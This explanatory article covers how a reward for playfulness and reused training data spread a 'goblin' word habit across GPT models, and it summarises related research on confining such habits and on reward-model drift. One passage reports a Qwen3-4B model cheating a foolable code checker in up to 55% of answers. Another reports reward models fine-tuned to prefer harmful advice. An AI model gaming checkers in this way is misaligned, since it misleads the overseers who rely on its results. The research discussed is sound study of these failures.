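The policy could pick up the word "goblin" whether the reward model favoured the word itself or only playfulness. Reinforcement learning usually applies an answer's advantage to all its tokens, so a word that tends to appear in well-rewarded answers becomes more probable even if it contributed nothing to the score. The two cases need different fixes, however. A reward model that favours goblins needs new comparisons to correct it, while a reward for playfulness would need some limit on how often the policy repeats the same joke.

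### Spread within a training run

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, it tracked how often the policy mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

This is what one would expect if training had made the word more likely in every context. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of the score that the output layer gives it. If training raises the score of "goblin" by 1.1 everywhere, its odds triple everywhere, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3. In an invented example, the word might go from 3% to about 9% of Nerdy answers and from 0.04% to 0.12% of the others. Nerdy answers would still contain the word far more often, so it can be heavily concentrated under one prompt even if training has made it more common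 under all of them.

Parallel curves are good evidence of transfer within a run, but another change in the same training could have raised both rates. OpenAI doesn't report a control run without the Nerdy reward, and says only that the evidence taken together suggests transfer from the Nerdy training.

### Carry-over to the next model

A habit can also pass from one model to the next if developers reuse the first model's answers as training data. OpenAI describes a loop:

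1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The policy uses the word in more of its rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model becomes more likely to write the word.

Selection can strengthen the loop. Developers usually keep the rollouts that score well, so if the reward favours goblins, the word will appear more often in the kept examples than in the rollouts as a whole. For example, if it appears in 2% of all rollouts but 4% of those kept, the next model learns from examples with twice the original rate before its own reinforcement learning begins. If the developers store the answers without the Nerdy prompt, the next model also learns the word as part of its ordinary style.

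OpenAI searched the data used in the supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The released GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for transfer within a run. "Many" examples could be a tiny share of a large dataset, and OpenAI doesn't compare the number with the number in an earlier dataset. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its reinforcement learning may still have included the Nerdy reward. The habit could have come from the reused answers, the reward, or both. Training one version with filtered data and another without the reward would show how much each contributed.

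### The fixes and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, the shares above imply that the change would cut total mentions by about two-thirds and leave the other third.

The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes address the cause but help only models trained afterwards. The filter also has to allow for legitimate uses of those words, or it will remove good answers about folklore and wildlife.

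GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees noticed that it often mentioned goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI instructed Codex never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

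This instruction left the trained habit in the model's parameters, just as OpenAI's earlier system prompt change had done with GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like goblins.

The instruction became public before OpenAI explained it. OpenAI had posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub among the files for Codex, where it appeared twice in the same prompt, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, Wired reported on it the same day, and OpenAI published its account the next day.

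### Counting words to find a habit

OpenAI contrasts the goblin metaphors with faults that make an evaluation score drop or a training measurement jump. A stray metaphor does neither, because the answer containing it can still be correct, helpful and safe. The release tests that missed GPT-4o's flattery would probably have missed the goblins too, unless an expert tester happened to see several of them.

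Word counts can reveal such a habit, but they need a lot of text. Suppose a word appears in one of every 10,000 answers from the old model, and the new model uses it 175% more. In 10,000 answers from each, a developer would expect about one use from the old model and three from the new, a difference that could easily be chance. In a million answers from each, the expected counts are 100 and 275, and chance would typically change them by only about 10 and 17. OpenAI could count words in ChatGPT's live traffic, which provides plenty of text, but only after a model is released.

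The first check covered "goblin" and "gremlin" because one researcher had asked for them. Comparing the frequency of every word would also have covered "raccoon" and "pigeon", but it produces false alarms. If each of 50,000 words has a 1% chance of being flagged by accident, about 500 will be. Someone still has to read examples, as OpenAI must have done to rule out "frog" as part of the problem. Counting single words can also miss longer patterns, such as the opening line that most of the Qwen3 stories shared.

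### Outside checks and rival explanations

OpenAI is explaining its own mistake, and its account relies on rewards, training data and conversations that outsiders can't inspect. Outsiders can more easily confirm the habit itself. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Arena had plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" by successive GPT models and confirmed the habit in its own traffic, where it didn't tell the models to avoid mentioning creatures.

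The post's own tests found little sign of the habit. They put short questions to five GPT models, ten times each, with reasoning set to high. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" as its favourite word of the form "g…n" in eight of ten attempts, but GPT-5.5 never did. The post concluded that the habit was probably not a product of RLHF, and slightly favoured coding personas as the explanation.

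These tests were poorly suited to detecting the habit because most required a one-word answer, while users had seen goblins as metaphors in longer explanations. Ten answers per model are also too few to reveal an occasional metaphor. Playful prompts also seem to make goblins more likely. One commenter who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, and told it that he liked the goblins, got them in every other reply.

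People had also proposed other causes:

- The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters loved goblins and that training exaggerated their taste. A later note under the post credits him with being right, but OpenAI confirms only part of this. It blames a reward signal and doesn't mention raters. Mother Jones describes the rewards as rankings by human evaluators, which OpenAI's post doesn't establish either.
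- Andy Ayrey, another commentator, suspected heavy training on code, since engineers often call baffling faults "cursed". Programmers have long used gnomes and gremlins as shorthand for hidden trouble, so this could explain why the model reached for goblins instead of some other image. It doesn't explain the concentration under the Nerdy prompt.
- A Hacker News user suggested a deliberate watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model's text. Nothing in OpenAI's account supports this.

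The code explanation and OpenAI's can both be true, because reinforcement learning can only reward a word the model already produces at least occasionally. OpenAI's 66.7% figure also covers only ChatGPT, so it doesn't rule out a separate source of goblins in Codex.

### Training goblins under different system prompts

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training, but they can train a smaller model to mention goblins and see which prompts bring the habit out. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a language model, all containing the word "goblin", with the same system prompt before every example. They then tested the trained model with that prompt and with others. Repeating this for 15 system prompts and four behaviours across the two models gave 120 fine-tuned models.

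When the models were trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. The Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under the training prompt and 50.5% under other prompts, and the Qwen model did so in 56.0% and 39.4%. When the training prompt was one called Playful Mentor, whose name resembles the wording of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

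Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close a prompt is to the model's default behaviour. They recorded the model's hidden states on 10,000 web texts, with each system prompt and with none, and measured the distance between the averages. The further a prompt was from the default before training, the less the habit spread beyond it. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so the distance is useful for ranking prompts but can't be used to predict how far a given habit will spread.

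The Playful Mentor result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that the habit spread from a playful personality. Training history may be one reason. When the team trained a model on goblins without a system prompt and then again under another prompt, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. If earlier GPT-5 models had already learned some goblin talk as part of their ordinary style, the effects of later Nerdy training could have spread more easily. The results may also differ solely because the experiment used written examples, whereas OpenAI's account begins with a reward.

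The team also tested a way to confine a habit to the prompt it was trained under. While the model trained under one prompt, they used a KL penalty to limit its drift under the default prompt, rather than on the training prompts as usual. This cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama, without lowering the rate under the training prompt. Mixing the original model's answers to ordinary prompts into the training data worked about as well.

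A reinforcement learning test used coding problems with a checker that the model could fool. After standard GRPO training with one prompt, Qwen3-4B cheated in 42% to 55% of answers under each of the four test prompts, including one that explicitly forbade cheating. The new penalty reduced this to at most 0.2%. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy under the training prompt rose only from 38.0% to 40.7%, compared with 44.2% for the new penalty. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so that advantage is less certain than the drop in cheating.

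### How 1,000 comparisons from one field changed a reward model

In OpenAI's account, the Nerdy reward applied under one prompt, but the policy showed the habit outside it too. A reward model can also extend a narrow preference to other subjects. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two existing 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen3. Each run used 1,000 pairs of answers to either medical or financial questions. One answer in each pair gave sound advice and the other gave plausible but harmful advice, and the harmful one was always labelled as preferred.

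A different language model wrote 799 test pairs across eight fields, including law, sport and relationships, so the reward models could not simply recognise one model's style. The researchers also kept the two answers in each training pair similar in length and caution.

As a control, they trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the labels preferred the politer one. The table shows how often the Llama reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

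| Fine-tuning | Medical | Financial | Relationships | All eight fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Politeness, medical pairs | 22% | 3% | 2% | 9.5% |
| Harmful advice, medical pairs | 99% | 83% | 55% | 87.6% |
| Harmful advice, financial pairs | 97% | 100% | 90% | 97.6% |

The reward model with medical training preferred harmful advice 86.0% of the time in the seven fields it had not trained on, and the one with financial training did so 97.3% of the time. The Qwen reward model gave similar results, at about 90% and 95%.

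The control shows that the reversal came mainly from the harmful labels, but the politeness training also raised the preference for harmful answers, to 9.5%, or to 19.4% when the researchers updated all the parameters instead of a small add-on. The politer answers were also 29% longer and more cautiously worded, and the harmful test answers contained more cautious wording than the sound ones. The reward model may therefore have learned to prefer cautious wording and favoured the harmful test answers because of it. This would be closer to the goblin case than the main experiment is, because a preference for a style would have affected answers where that style should not have mattered.

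Politeness training also reduced the average margin by which the Llama reward model scored sound answers above harmful ones, from 37 points to 3. If a developer adds this score to other rewards without rescaling it, the score will have about one-twelfth as much influence on the choice between sound and harmful answers.

The arithmetic of the score explains how such a small amount of training could reverse the preference. The reward model turns its final hidden state $h$ into a score with a fixed list of weights $w$:

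$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between them. The lengths multiply to about 144 and hardly change in training, so the score depends almost entirely on the angle. At first the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones, which gives scores of about 30 and −7. After politeness training, the two angles were only 1.2° apart, and sound answers still scored higher. After training on harmful medical advice, they were 1.05° apart in the opposite order, and harmful answers scored 2.6 points higher. The angles had already moved much closer together after 10 of the 63 training steps, when the reward model still gave sound advice higher scores. Puri and Prakash have not shown that this narrowing is necessary for the reversal.

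The new preference did not extend to harmful answers in general. On 800 pairs of answers to eight broad questions, such as what to do when bored or how to rule the world, the Llama reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 16.9% of pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. The rate was highest on a question about a husband, which resembles a request for advice, and close to zero on one about historical figures.

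Scores on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, were little warning. The Llama reward model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training, but both scores were still higher than the original Qwen reward model's 77.9. A developer who fine-tunes a shared reward model for one personality or subject would learn more by using it to score the same answers on other subjects before and after fine-tuning.

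Nearly all of these results come from single runs, and both reward models come from the same laboratory. The researchers did not train a policy against the altered reward models, so it is unknown how much of the preference would reach a chatbot's answers.
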